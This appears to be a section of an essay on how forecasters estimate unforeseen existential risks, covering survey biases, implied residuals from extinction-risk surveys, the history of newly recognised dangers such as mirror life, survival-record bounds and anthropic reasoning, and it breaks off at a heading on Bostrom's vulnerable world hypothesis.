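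When a list omits a lot, both biases make the estimate for "other" too low, because people forget the missing causes and an equal split gives them too small a share. When a list omits little, people have little to forget, so the equal split probably dominates and inflates "other". Knowledge should reduce both biases, but nobody knows much about what the residual contains in existential risk. When forecasters have a line for it, little except the layout of the list keeps them from giving it an equal share.

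The two effects are hard to separate in real data. The doctors in Redelmeier and colleagues' study gave gastroenteritis a 31% probability when the list had three categories and 16% when it had six, close to the 33% and 17% that an equal split would give. Support theory also predicts a drop, because the longer list reminded doctors of other diseases. Fox and Clemen conclude that forgetting, ambiguous categories and participants' assumptions about what the experimenter wants cannot fully explain why estimates depend on how a list is divided.

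Ord's table has eleven rows for single causes, so an equal share would be about 9% of the sum. His row for unforeseen risks makes up 18%. A bias towards equal shares would have lowered that figure, so it probably doesn't explain why the figure is high, though Ord also estimated each row's probability directly rather than dividing up a fixed total.

The distinction between a direct probability and a share matters because almost everyone agrees that extinction in a given century is less likely than not. If a forecaster considers each cause as a separate yes-or-no question, an equal split between the two answers gives 50%, far above any sensible estimate for most causes. Even a slight bias towards 50% would inflate the estimate for every named cause, but it would inflate the estimate for "other" only if the survey lists it.

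### What two surveys imply

The best-known surveys of extinction risk have no separate question about other causes, but they do have one about total risk. A reader can therefore subtract the estimates for the named causes from the total to get an implied estimate for all other causes.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey, the median participant put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19%. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, most of them specialists in a particular danger. Participants forecast the chance that fewer than 5,000 people would be alive by 2100, exchanged arguments and revised their answers.

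| Median probability of extinction by 2100 | 2008 survey | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | | |
| All wars | 4% | | |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 0.5% | | |
| **Total risk** | 19% | 1% | 6% |
| **Implied residual, by subtraction** | 1.4% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

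The 2008 calculation also subtracts 0.08% for natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism. The tournament's estimates for natural causes were too small to change the rounded results.

The 2008 residual depends on how the listed risks are combined. Subtracting their sum from the total leaves 1.4%, while the product formula, which assumes the causes are independent, gives 3.1%. Nuclear war is also part of "all wars", and leaving out its separate line raises the two results to 2.4% and 4.0%. The implied residual is therefore between 7% and 21% of the total, assuming the participants' answers were consistent. It has to cover asteroids, climate change and physics accidents as well as unforeseen dangers.

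In the tournament, the choice of formula makes little difference. The implied residual is about half of the superforecasters' total and about a quarter of the experts', but in absolute terms the experts left nearly three times as much for other causes. The superforecasters' larger share therefore doesn't show that they worry more about the unknown. Their median total of exactly 1% also looks rounded, and if the typical superforecaster really meant 0.7%, the residual would fall by more than half.

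Both implied residuals are below Ord's 5.3% for unforeseen and "other" risks together, most of them well below, though the 2008 figure comes fairly close on the most generous calculation. A lower residual is unsurprising, because Ord's figure covers more than extinction and the forecasters were more optimistic than he was about most of the named causes.

### Why medians do not add up

A more basic problem with the subtraction is that every figure in the table is a median, and the medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the total, even if every forecaster's own answers do. A median is the answer of the middle person when everyone's answers are put in order, and that person may be different for each question.

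Suppose three invented forecasters each believe that nothing outside the list can cause extinction, but disagree about which named danger is the serious one.

| | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 9% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| Second forecaster | 1% | 9% | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| Third forecaster | 1% | 1% | 9% | 0% | 11% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 11% |

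Subtracting the medians for the named causes from the median total leaves 8%, although all three forecasters gave other causes zero.

The error can also go the other way. If each forecaster instead gives 0% to a different one of the three dangers, 5% to each of the other two, and 2% to other causes, every total is 12%. The median for each danger is then 5%, and the three medians add up to 15%, so the implied residual is minus 3%.

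The medians for each danger add up to the median total if forecasters fall in the same order, from least to most worried, on every danger. This is partly true, since some forecasters are gloomier than others in general, but specialists often disagree about which danger is greatest. Estimates of extinction risk also tend to include a few very high answers among many low ones. With both this disagreement and this skew, the separate medians usually add up to less than the median total, which makes the implied residual too large.

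The tournament experts' forecasts show that this is only a tendency. The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their medians for AI (12%) and nuclear war (8%) already add up to their median total of 20%, and engineered pathogens (3%) bring the sum to 23%. Subtracting these causes from the total would leave a negative chance for all other causes, which the experts surely did not believe.

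The excess arises partly because the tournament's figures for single causes came from specialists in each cause. The AI and nuclear medians therefore come from different people, and neither group need agree with the wider group of experts who estimated the total. Overlap between the causes could also explain some of the excess. But support theory also predicts that answers to separate questions about specific causes will add up to too much. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves warned that this effect, which they called unpacking bias, had probably influenced the 2008 results. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and that could have raised the medians for named causes.

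The implied residuals are therefore weak evidence. They show that the typical forecaster's answers are compatible with a residual of around a percentage point, but not that any forecaster held that view. Calculating each forecaster's residual from their own answers and then taking the median would remove the problem with medians, but not the biases in the answers.

Better questions could reduce those biases. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, rather than comparing one specific diagnosis with everything else. A survey could do this by asking about unlisted dangers such as nanotechnology and physics accidents individually, and about unforeseen dangers separately.

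A second improvement would be to ask each forecaster how likely extinction is from any cause, and how likely it is from any of the causes on the list. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgement as a mixture of the evidence and a prior belief that gives each possibility an equal share of the probability. If that prior adds the same small amount to every answer, subtracting eight separate causes from one total adds the amount once and removes it eight times. A lift of 0.2 percentage points per answer would take 1.4 points off the residual, as much as the whole plain residual in 2008. The lift cannot have been that large for every cause in 2008, since two of the medians were 0.05% or less. Asking only the two questions could avoid most of this problem, because the lift would cancel when each forecaster's second answer is subtracted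 from their first.

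## Does the history of newly recognised dangers justify an allowance?

Fischhoff and colleagues knew what their students had forgotten because they had drawn the complete car diagram themselves. Nobody has a complete diagram of the dangers ahead of humanity, so the nearest substitute is to pick a past date, work out which dangers people could have listed then, and compare that list with today's.

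In a passage that Michael Dickens quotes in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Ord argues that scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years "would have missed most of the risks covered in this book". Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938, and biologists first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s. Nobody had built a computer by 1930, and scientists did not seriously discuss AI and its dangers until the 1950s. The idea that people could warm the planet dates from 1896, but it gained support only in the 1960s and wide recognition as a risk in the 1980s.

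Nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and AI would all have been omitted, yet they make up 99% of the risk that Ord's 2020 table gives to individually named causes. Experts have also misjudged developments only a few years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi told colleagues that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility", as Wiblin and colleagues mention, but by 1942 he and his team had produced one in Chicago.

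Ord's thought experiment is about scientists, though, and other people had imagined more. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) trace the idea of human extinction by self-improving machines to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. They find arguably the first discussion of atomic weapons as an existential risk in H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914). The chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out the basic principles of man-made warming in 1896. By 1930, then, someone had already described three of the four dangers that Ord says scientists would have missed, so those three were unlisted rather than unforeseen.

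The 1930 case therefore supports a large allowance for everything missing from a list, but a smaller one for dangers that nobody has described. In practice, the two allowances are hard to separate. An assessor in 1930 who had read Butler and Wells would also have read about poisonous comets and new predatory animals, and would have had little reason to pick out thinking machines.

### When people recognised ten dangers

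Historians of the idea of extinction have compiled many of the dates needed for a fuller test. The table below draws mainly on Beard and Bronson, Ord, and Moynihan's *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020). Some of the dates are debatable, especially those in the last column.

| Danger | Became possible | First description | Serious scientific attention |
|---|---|---|---|
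| Ignition of the atmosphere by a bomb | Never | 1942 | 1942 |
| Nuclear war | 1945 | 1914 | 1945 |
| AI that escapes human control | Not yet | 1863 | 1950s |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | 1974 |
| Engineered pandemic | Unclear | By 1975 | 1975 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | Always | 1773 | 1980 |
| Nuclear winter | Soon after 1945 | 1982 | 1983 |
| Warming from fossil fuels | 19th century | 1896 | 1980s |
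| Self-replicating nanotechnology | Not yet | 1986 | 1986 |
| Mirror life | Not yet | 1992 | 2024 |

People described most of the human-made dangers before anyone could cause them. Ozone loss and nuclear winter are the clear exceptions, because people had been able to cause them for decades before they knew it. Both are atmospheric side effects of technologies built for other purposes.

The delay was longest for nuclear winter, considering how many people were looking for dangers, but they had other mechanisms in mind. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that someone could build a "cobalt bomb" able to kill everything on Earth. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that fallout from hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. Researchers, including Carl Sagan, did not realise until 1982 and 1983 that smoke could rise into the stratosphere,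 too high for rain to wash it out, and cause a nuclear winter.

Aird, commenting on Dickens's essay, pointed out that this history supports two opposite lessons: that people can overlook a serious danger for decades, and that they also worry about mechanisms that later turn out to matter little. He thought the evidence for each was fairly weak. Ord did not consider the people who worried early misguided, because they were right to suspect the weapon even though nobody had yet found the mechanism that mattered. If so, an assessor in 1960 might have given nuclear war a sensible probability for the wrong reasons, and adding an allowance for undiscovered mechanisms would then have made the estimate too high.

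### Are the discoveries running out?

Ord suggested in the same interview that someone should plot these discoveries over time to see whether they are running out. Nobody seems to have published such a plot, and two related works do not count new dangers by date. *Timeline of existential risk* sorts events by type, including conferences, budgets and films. Globaia has charted five historical "moods" about extinction, with a count of the moments in each.

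The ten dangers above give a very rough rate. Nine gained serious scientific attention between 1942 and the end of the 1980s, about two per decade. Only mirror life has done so since, which is about one in four decades.

The list is short and somewhat arbitrary, and recent dangers are the most likely to be missing from it, so the apparent slowdown may not be real. Chemists described the danger of mirror life in 1992, but it only became prominent 32 years later. A danger first described in 2005 may likewise not be prominent yet.

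The earlier burst may also have been partly a backlog of old dangers that scientists were slow to recognise. Émile Torres, writing in Salon (2023), finds four ruptures in Western thinking about extinction since the mid-19th century, three of them in the past 80 years. Moynihan attributes part of the delay to scientists' view, from the 1830s, that catastrophes were a disreputable kind of explanation, which he says held back research on large-scale disasters for more than a century. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, and in 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Asteroids had been a danger since the Earth formed, so the late date reflects the state of geology and not any change in the risk.

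Discoveries also cluster when a science matures. Ozone loss, asteroid and comet impacts, and nuclear winter all became prominent within about ten years, and all three depend on an understanding of the upper atmosphere. A count of dangers per decade would include them as three separate surprises, although they came partly from the same scientific advance.

### Mirror life, the newest entry

Ord's 2020 table has no row for mirror life, so this danger can show how quickly such a list goes out of date. Many biological molecules have two mirror-image forms, and living things overwhelmingly use only one. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) explains that a cell made entirely of the opposite forms should in theory work like an ordinary one. But immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly depend on molecules having the usual form, so they might not work against a mirror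 bacterium. The bacterium could feed on nutrients that are identical to their mirror images, such as carbon dioxide.

The 1992 warning was a short one in *Science*, published after another team had made the first mirror-image protein. Biologists did not take it up. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a meeting in Virginia in February 2019, where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists discussed exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a leading candidate, and the foundation awarded $4 million for such work that year. One participant later recalled that there were no immunologists or infectious disease specialists in the room.

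Meanwhile the biologist Kevin Esvelt had begun to study the danger, funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman took them to ecologists and immunologists, who could not find a flaw in them either. A larger group, which included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, then spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the danger.

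In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published the warning in *Science* as *Confronting risks of mirror life*. An accompanying 299-page technical report concluded that nobody should develop mirror bacteria. Two of the 38 signatories wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology they were now warning against.

Institutions responded fairly quickly to concerns about mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several American funders ruled out paying for research aimed at creating mirror life. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief on the subject. The United Nations University describes the risks from mirror molecules as low and those from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*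 (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) still put its possible creation 10 to 30 years away.

Scientists disagree about how serious the danger from mirror life is. One expert consulted for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) answered "Not at all", because nobody has come close to making it. The biotechnologist Andrew Ellington told Ornes that it was "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Critics point out that some sugars already occur in both mirror-image forms, and that immune systems recognise both. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but Ireland reports that the evidence that the bacteria could evade immune defences is weaker. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop at which one speaker concluded that significant evidence for assessing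 the threat was lacking.

Whatever the eventual verdict, the case only partly fits Ord's argument. The danger was missing from his list, but it was not strictly unforeseen, since he could in principle have found the 1992 warning. People also recognised it at least a decade before anyone could build the organism, which gives them time to prevent it. They did so by combining what chemists, synthetic biologists and immunologists already knew separately, so some of the residual may consist of dangers that specialists could identify now if they talked to each other. Aird made a related point when Dickens doubted that present-day thinking can reveal dangers from future technology, replying that it had already done so for AI, nanotechnology and engineered diseases.

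### How many new dangers turn out to be real

A newly recognised danger often looks smaller once people study it. Edward Teller's 1942 fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere is an extreme example. His colleagues quickly dismissed it, although the well-known Los Alamos report on the question dates from April 1946, after the United States had used the bomb on two cities. Anders Sandberg discusses the report in *Don't Worry*.

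Ord's interview describes several more dangers that looked less serious after closer study. Scientists once suspected that the Toba supervolcano had nearly wiped out humanity about 74,000 years ago, because human DNA seemed to show a population collapse at around the same time, but the dates did not quite match. Gamma-ray bursts, which American satellites detected by accident while monitoring for Soviet nuclear tests, seemed alarming because they concentrate their energy into narrow beams that travel a long way. Ord worked out that a narrower beam reaches further but exposes the same total volume of space to a lethal dose. He also found good evidence that carbon dioxide alone cannot turn the Earth into another Venus, though he could not fully rule out a slightly milder version with 40 degrees of warming.

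Other dangers shrank because people acted. CFCs were destroying the ozone layer until governments phased them out, and asteroids became less worrying because astronomers found most of the large ones and checked their paths. These cases are less reassuring than the false alarms, because people can't act against a danger they haven't noticed.

None of the ten dangers has caused an existential catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence that the risk from them is low. Three of them are not yet possible. Even if the others together had carried a 50% risk per century, humanity would have had a 57% chance of surviving the 80 years since 1945.

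### From a count to a probability

These pieces can produce an estimate. Let N be the number of dangers that people will newly recognise over the next century, q the chance that each is real and serious enough to destroy humanity's potential, and s the chance that a real one strikes before the century ends. If the dangers are independent, the allowance is:

allowance = 1 − (1 − q × s)ᴺ

If people recognise one new danger per decade, N is 10 over a century. If a fifth of these dangers are real and each real one has a 1% chance of striking, each new danger contributes 0.2%, and all ten contribute 2.0%.

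All of these inputs are uncertain. New dangers could be recognised at a rate of one in four decades, as since 1990, or two per decade, as before, and AI-driven research could raise the rate further. The proportion that are real and serious could be half, on a generous reading of the ten dangers in the table, or 5%, because the table leaves out forgotten scares. Ord's estimates of the chance that a danger strikes range from 0.1% for nuclear war to 10% for AI, among the man-made dangers he names.

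| Case | New dangers per decade | Chance each is real | Chance a real one strikes | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle values | 1 | 20% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Slow discovery | 0.25 | 20% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Fast discovery | 2 | 20% | 1% | 3.9% |
| Few are real | 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Half are real | 1 | 50% | 1% | 4.9% |
| Real ones rarely strike | 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Real ones often strike | 1 | 20% | 10% | 18% |
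| Everything low | 0.25 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Everything high | 2 | 50% | 10% | 64% |

The highest answer is about 5,000 times the lowest, and Ord's 3.3% and Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1% both fall well inside the range. With the middle values for the other inputs, Ord's figure requires a 1.7% chance that a real danger strikes, and Pamlin and Armstrong's requires 0.05%. The historical dates bear only on the pace of discovery, so the chance that a real danger strikes, which affects the answer most, has to be estimated some other way.

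Ord's table is one possible source for the average risk per danger. Averaging his estimates over the ten dangers, and counting zero for any that he does not estimate separately, gives 1.35%. Ten more dangers of that average size would carry a combined risk of 12.7%, but most of this comes from AI. Excluding AI gives 3.9%, close to Ord's own figure, and excluding engineered pandemics as well gives 0.25%. Including both but using James Fodor's much lower estimates for them also gives about 0.25%. The size of the allowance therefore depends mostly on whether the next century will bring another danger as large as Ord estimates AI to be. Because the record contains only one such case, which is itself disputed, it is a poor guide to how often such dangers arise.

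### Are newer dangers larger?

Dickens argues that technologies nobody has yet imagined may well bring even greater risks than those already recognised. He observes that in Ord's table the natural risks are the smallest, those that emerged in the 20th century are larger, and those that need future technology are the largest, a trend that would have to continue for his conclusion to hold. Dickens finds the argument compelling but is no more than 50% confident in it.

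He links larger estimates both to dangers that became possible more recently and to dangers that people recognised more recently. The dates fit the first pattern much better. Asteroid impacts have always been possible, nuclear war has been possible since 1945, and AI that could take control is still to come. The second pattern doesn't hold, because scientists recognised asteroids as a cause of mass extinction in 1980, well after they had begun to discuss AI, and Ord gives asteroids one of the smallest probabilities in his table.

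Dickens also considers a rival explanation, that all existential risks may be unlikely and assessors start with probabilities that are too high, which they reduce only as evidence comes in. A danger from future technology would then look large because nobody has had time to study it. Ord remarks, for example, that extinction by asteroid might seem very plausible to someone who knew only how violent impacts are, until they learned how long humanity had survived without one. Dickens notes that if this explanation is right, people should worry less about the known risks too.

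He was not persuaded. He replied that modern technology and global connections have no precedent, so most of human history is a poor guide, and that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. Those near misses are a good reason to think that some man-made dangers are serious, but they are much weaker evidence that newer ones are larger, since in Ord's table nuclear war is a hundred times less likely than AI to destroy humanity's potential.

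Nuclear war, the danger from modern weapons that people have studied longest, even gives the rival explanation some support. The 1955 warning said the best authorities were unanimous that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Ord now gives a full-scale nuclear war a 2% chance of ending humanity's potential. The comparison is loose because "might" is not a number, but expert concern about extinction seems to have fallen as knowledge grew.

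Aird replied in the comments that both explanations could be partly true, and that people might later lower their estimates even if they had made no mistake. Suppose humanity develops advanced AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology, and several decades pass without a catastrophe. That would be evidence about those technologies, and also about how dangerous advanced technology is in general and how well civilisation copes with it. People in 2070 could then reasonably estimate a lower risk from unforeseen dangers than people did in 2020.

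He did not think they should lower their estimates in advance. Someone who puts the risk from new technology at 10% already expects a 90% chance of surviving and revising the figure downwards, and a 10% chance that nobody will be able to revise it.

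## What does humanity's survival so far say about dangers nobody has listed?

Ord left unforeseen natural dangers out of his table because *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries, which limits how high the total natural risk can plausibly be, whatever its causes.

If all natural dangers together carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. At 0.1% per century the chance would be 14%, and at 0.01% it would be 82%. Humanity's survival record therefore almost rules out a risk of 1% and is mild evidence against 0.1%, but it barely helps distinguish 0.01% from zero.

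### How low the natural risk must be

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this reasoning into formal limits. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ per year, which makes the chance of surviving t years:

chance of survival = e^(−μt)

They compared each extinction rate with a rate of 1 in 100 million per year, at which humanity's survival so far would have been almost certain. They then calculated which rates would make that survival 10 times less likely than at the baseline rate, and which would make it a million times less likely. The table converts their annual limits to limits per century.

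| Start of the record | Length in years | Risk per century that makes survival 10 times less likely | Risk per century that makes it a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 0.12% | 0.69% |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 0.07% | 0.44% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.04% | 0.24% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.012% | 0.07% |

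The last row is less secure than it looks because it counts only the survival of the genus, which has lasted two million years. *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals all died out in that time.

Ord's 2020 table puts the total natural risk at 0.01% per century, close to the limit in that last row. Fossils of related species also support his estimate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a median lifespan of 620,000 years for species in the human lineage, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction rate is constant, those lifespans imply a risk of about 0.01% per century. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals implies 0.018%.

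The natural dangers Ord lists account for almost all of his 0.01% estimate of natural risk. Even with the 0.12% limit from the shortest record, natural dangers that nobody has listed could add at most about 0.11%, a thirtieth of the 3.3% that Ord gives to unforeseen human-made dangers.

The limit is also probably generous. Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that humans spent about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years on a single continent, where one regional disaster might have killed them all. They now live almost everywhere and grow many different crops. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years. At that rate, humans have probably lived through about a dozen.

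But humanity's survival record covers only extinction. A natural disaster could also permanently end civilisation without killing everyone, and the record for that is much shorter because farming began only about 12,000 years ago. By the same arithmetic, 120 centuries without such a disaster rule out, at 95% confidence, only a constant risk above about 2.5% per century. Geological evidence about particular hazards suggests that the real risk is far lower, but it does not cover hazards nobody has identified.

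### Why the record says so little about human-made danger

The argument needs a risk that has stayed the same or fallen. People have had nuclear weapons only since 1945, about 81 years. If human-made dangers have carried a constant risk r per century since then, the chance of surviving those years is:

chance of survival = (1 − r)^0.81

Humanity's chance of surviving since 1945 drops to 5% only when the risk per century, r, reaches about 97.5%, so at 95% confidence the record excludes only risks higher than that. The chance of surviving would have been 86% at Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 per century and 99.9% at a risk of 1 in 1,000, so survival is almost equally compatible with both.

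Even this overstates what we can learn from the record about unforeseen dangers. Many of them may depend on technologies that do not exist yet, so humanity has no record of surviving them. The risk has also changed since 1945, because the number of weapons and the range of available technologies have changed.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risk is probably larger than natural risk, though they acknowledge that the evidence is speculative. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest annual limit on natural risk. This estimate depends on their assumed extinction rate and Kennedy's impression of the odds.

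Ord accepted in the interview that people may have survived natural disasters partly because they are hard to wipe out, which would also help against man-made ones. But they may have survived simply because large asteroids rarely hit the Earth, which would offer no protection against man-made disasters. Wiblin said he would expect far more medium-sized disasters than occur, so his picture of the world must be missing some source of safety. Ord agreed that, judging by the record, people rarely try to do terrible things, but he warned that this would be little reassurance if a hundred times as many people gained the means.

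Natural diseases are a borderline case, because modern travel can spread an outbreak that would once have stayed local. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues still use the survival record to calculate that anyone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 per year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied that risk at least 14-fold, and perhaps 870-fold. Ord does not count such pandemics as natural, because his argument from survival does not safely cover them.

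The survival record can also be evidence about a human activity if the same process occurs naturally on a larger scale. High-energy cosmic rays cause collisions like those in particle accelerators, so any disaster that such collisions could trigger, including one that no physicist has imagined, should already have happened somewhere. Most technologies that worry risk assessors have no such natural counterpart.

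### The problem that nobody observes an extinction

People can examine humanity's record only if humanity has survived. This may create an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave observers. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this effect makes people underestimate the most destructive risks.

In their example, 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a giant eruption in a given million years, and only a tenth of the populations that suffer one survive. Eruptions strike 500 planets and leave survivors on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Observers who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If an event always killed everyone, observers would never find one in their planet's past, however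 common such events were.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this could spoil their limits. They added a step that humans must complete before they can study their own past, such as developing language or science, and tried four models of how long it takes. In the simplest, the step is equally likely to happen in any year. The limits then rise by less than a factor of two, even if the step usually takes billions of years, because at a high extinction rate nearly all of the few species that reached science would have reached it early. If species typically lasted 1,000 years, those that produced scientists would usually have about 1,000 years of history behind them, not 200,000.

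This reply fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop. If every species needed exactly 200,000 years to develop it, all observers would find a record at least that long, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because it allows no chance of an early start. They point to art and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. In the interview, Koehler raised the same worry about species that go extinct before developing science, and Ord conceded that it made the argument more complicated.

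Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to avoid the problem by using evidence from beyond the Earth about events that permanently sterilise or destroy a planet. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes or exotic matter, and people would be here to notice if one had. This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, because the destruction would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it arrived.

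Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk of vacuum decay from when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets formed earlier. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on those early planets, since few regions of space would last long enough to produce late ones. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that these events happen less than about once in a billion years, which is a risk below 1 in 10 million per century. This limit applies only to natural events that sterilise a planet, so it doesn't cover an undiscovered disease or a climate shock that killed only humans.

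Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet. A planet's formation date therefore tells us only about catastrophes that would also have prevented it from forming. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the date only for vacuum decay.

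Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that none of these corrections was necessary. He imagines a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth, and who knows as much about Earth's history as a human scientist does. She can treat humanity's long survival as ordinary evidence that the risk is low. The scientist has the same evidence, except that he also knows he is the human and not the Martian, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change an estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

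He accepts that, for any given true rate, survivors will tend to find too few eruptions in their past. But survival is also more likely if eruptions are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel out over a long record, so the observed rate is a fair guide to the true one. He thinks Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were wrong to treat the arrival of human observers as background knowledge, because it is evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes that evidence, he gets their original limits, even if science takes a fixed time.

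Thomas admits that his argument depends on a disputed view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. But the dispute makes little difference to the size of the residual. Unless science takes an almost fixed time to develop, the correction is less than twofold, and even a doubled limit on natural risk would be far below Ord's figure for unforeseen human-made danger.

### Estimating the total and subtracting what is known

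Since humanity's survival so far cannot put an upper limit on estimates of human-made risk, some writers have looked for arguments that estimate the total risk directly. An assessor could then subtract the listed dangers, and what remains would be the unlisted risk. Pamlin and Armstrong mention two such arguments in their Global Challenges Foundation report, one based on reasoning about observers and the other on the absence of aliens.

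The best-known argument from observers is the doomsday argument, which Leslie defended at length in *The End of the World*. Suppose humanity will number either 200 billion people or 20 trillion, and about 100 billion have been born so far. A person picked at random from everyone who will ever live is 100 times more likely to be the 100 billionth if the total is 200 billion. Someone who reasons as if they were picked this way should therefore shift strongly towards the smaller total, and so towards an early end from any cause. The main objection is that the answer depends on whether the person is supposedly picked from all humans, only those who understand the argument, or all intelligent beings in the universe. Bostrom rejects the argument for this reason, according to the essay *Against Anthropic Shadow*. Other critics reply that a person is more likely to exist at all if the total is large,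 which cancels the shift.

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) disputes that second reply and puts the annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, or about 18% per century. If those catastrophes are existential, subtracting Ord's estimates for all his listed dangers leaves at least 3.7% for unforeseen ones, close to his own 3.3%. This match means little, because the same subtraction with Fodor's much lower figures for AI and engineered pandemics leaves about 16%. The method therefore assigns more risk to unforeseen dangers whenever an assessor lowers the estimates for listed ones, even if nobody has learned anything new about either.

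The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of alien civilisations. One explanation is that intelligent species usually destroy themselves before they can spread. If so, the silence is evidence of a high total risk, which would include dangers that humans have not thought of. The main objection is that life may rarely begin, or may rarely become intelligent. In that case, humanity has already passed the difficult step, and the silence is not evidence about its future.

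Subtracting the listed risks from a total is difficult here too. The silence is evidence about whether a species ever destroys itself before it spreads, not about the risk in a particular century. It is also poor evidence about AI, the largest risk in Ord's table, because machines that replaced their makers might spread through the galaxy themselves. A total based on the silence might therefore not include the risk from AI, so an assessor could not simply subtract Ord's 10% for AI from it.

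Few assessors use either argument. Ord told Wiblin and Koehler that he found reasoning about observers so complicated that no argument in his book actively depends on it. He added that some theories in the field, if true, could still create problems for parts of what he had written.

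## Will faster scientific discovery, driven by AI, create dangers nobody has foreseen?

Humanity's survival so far is a poor guide to how dangerous future inventions will be. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial ideas and technologies, and some have been grey, for mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom believes that nobody has drawn one yet, but only by luck, because people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

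Bostrom argues that humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Nobody knew bombs would be this difficult to make when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the glass, and extortionists, fanatics and the merely curious would destroy many cities.

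### What Bostrom claims and what he leaves open

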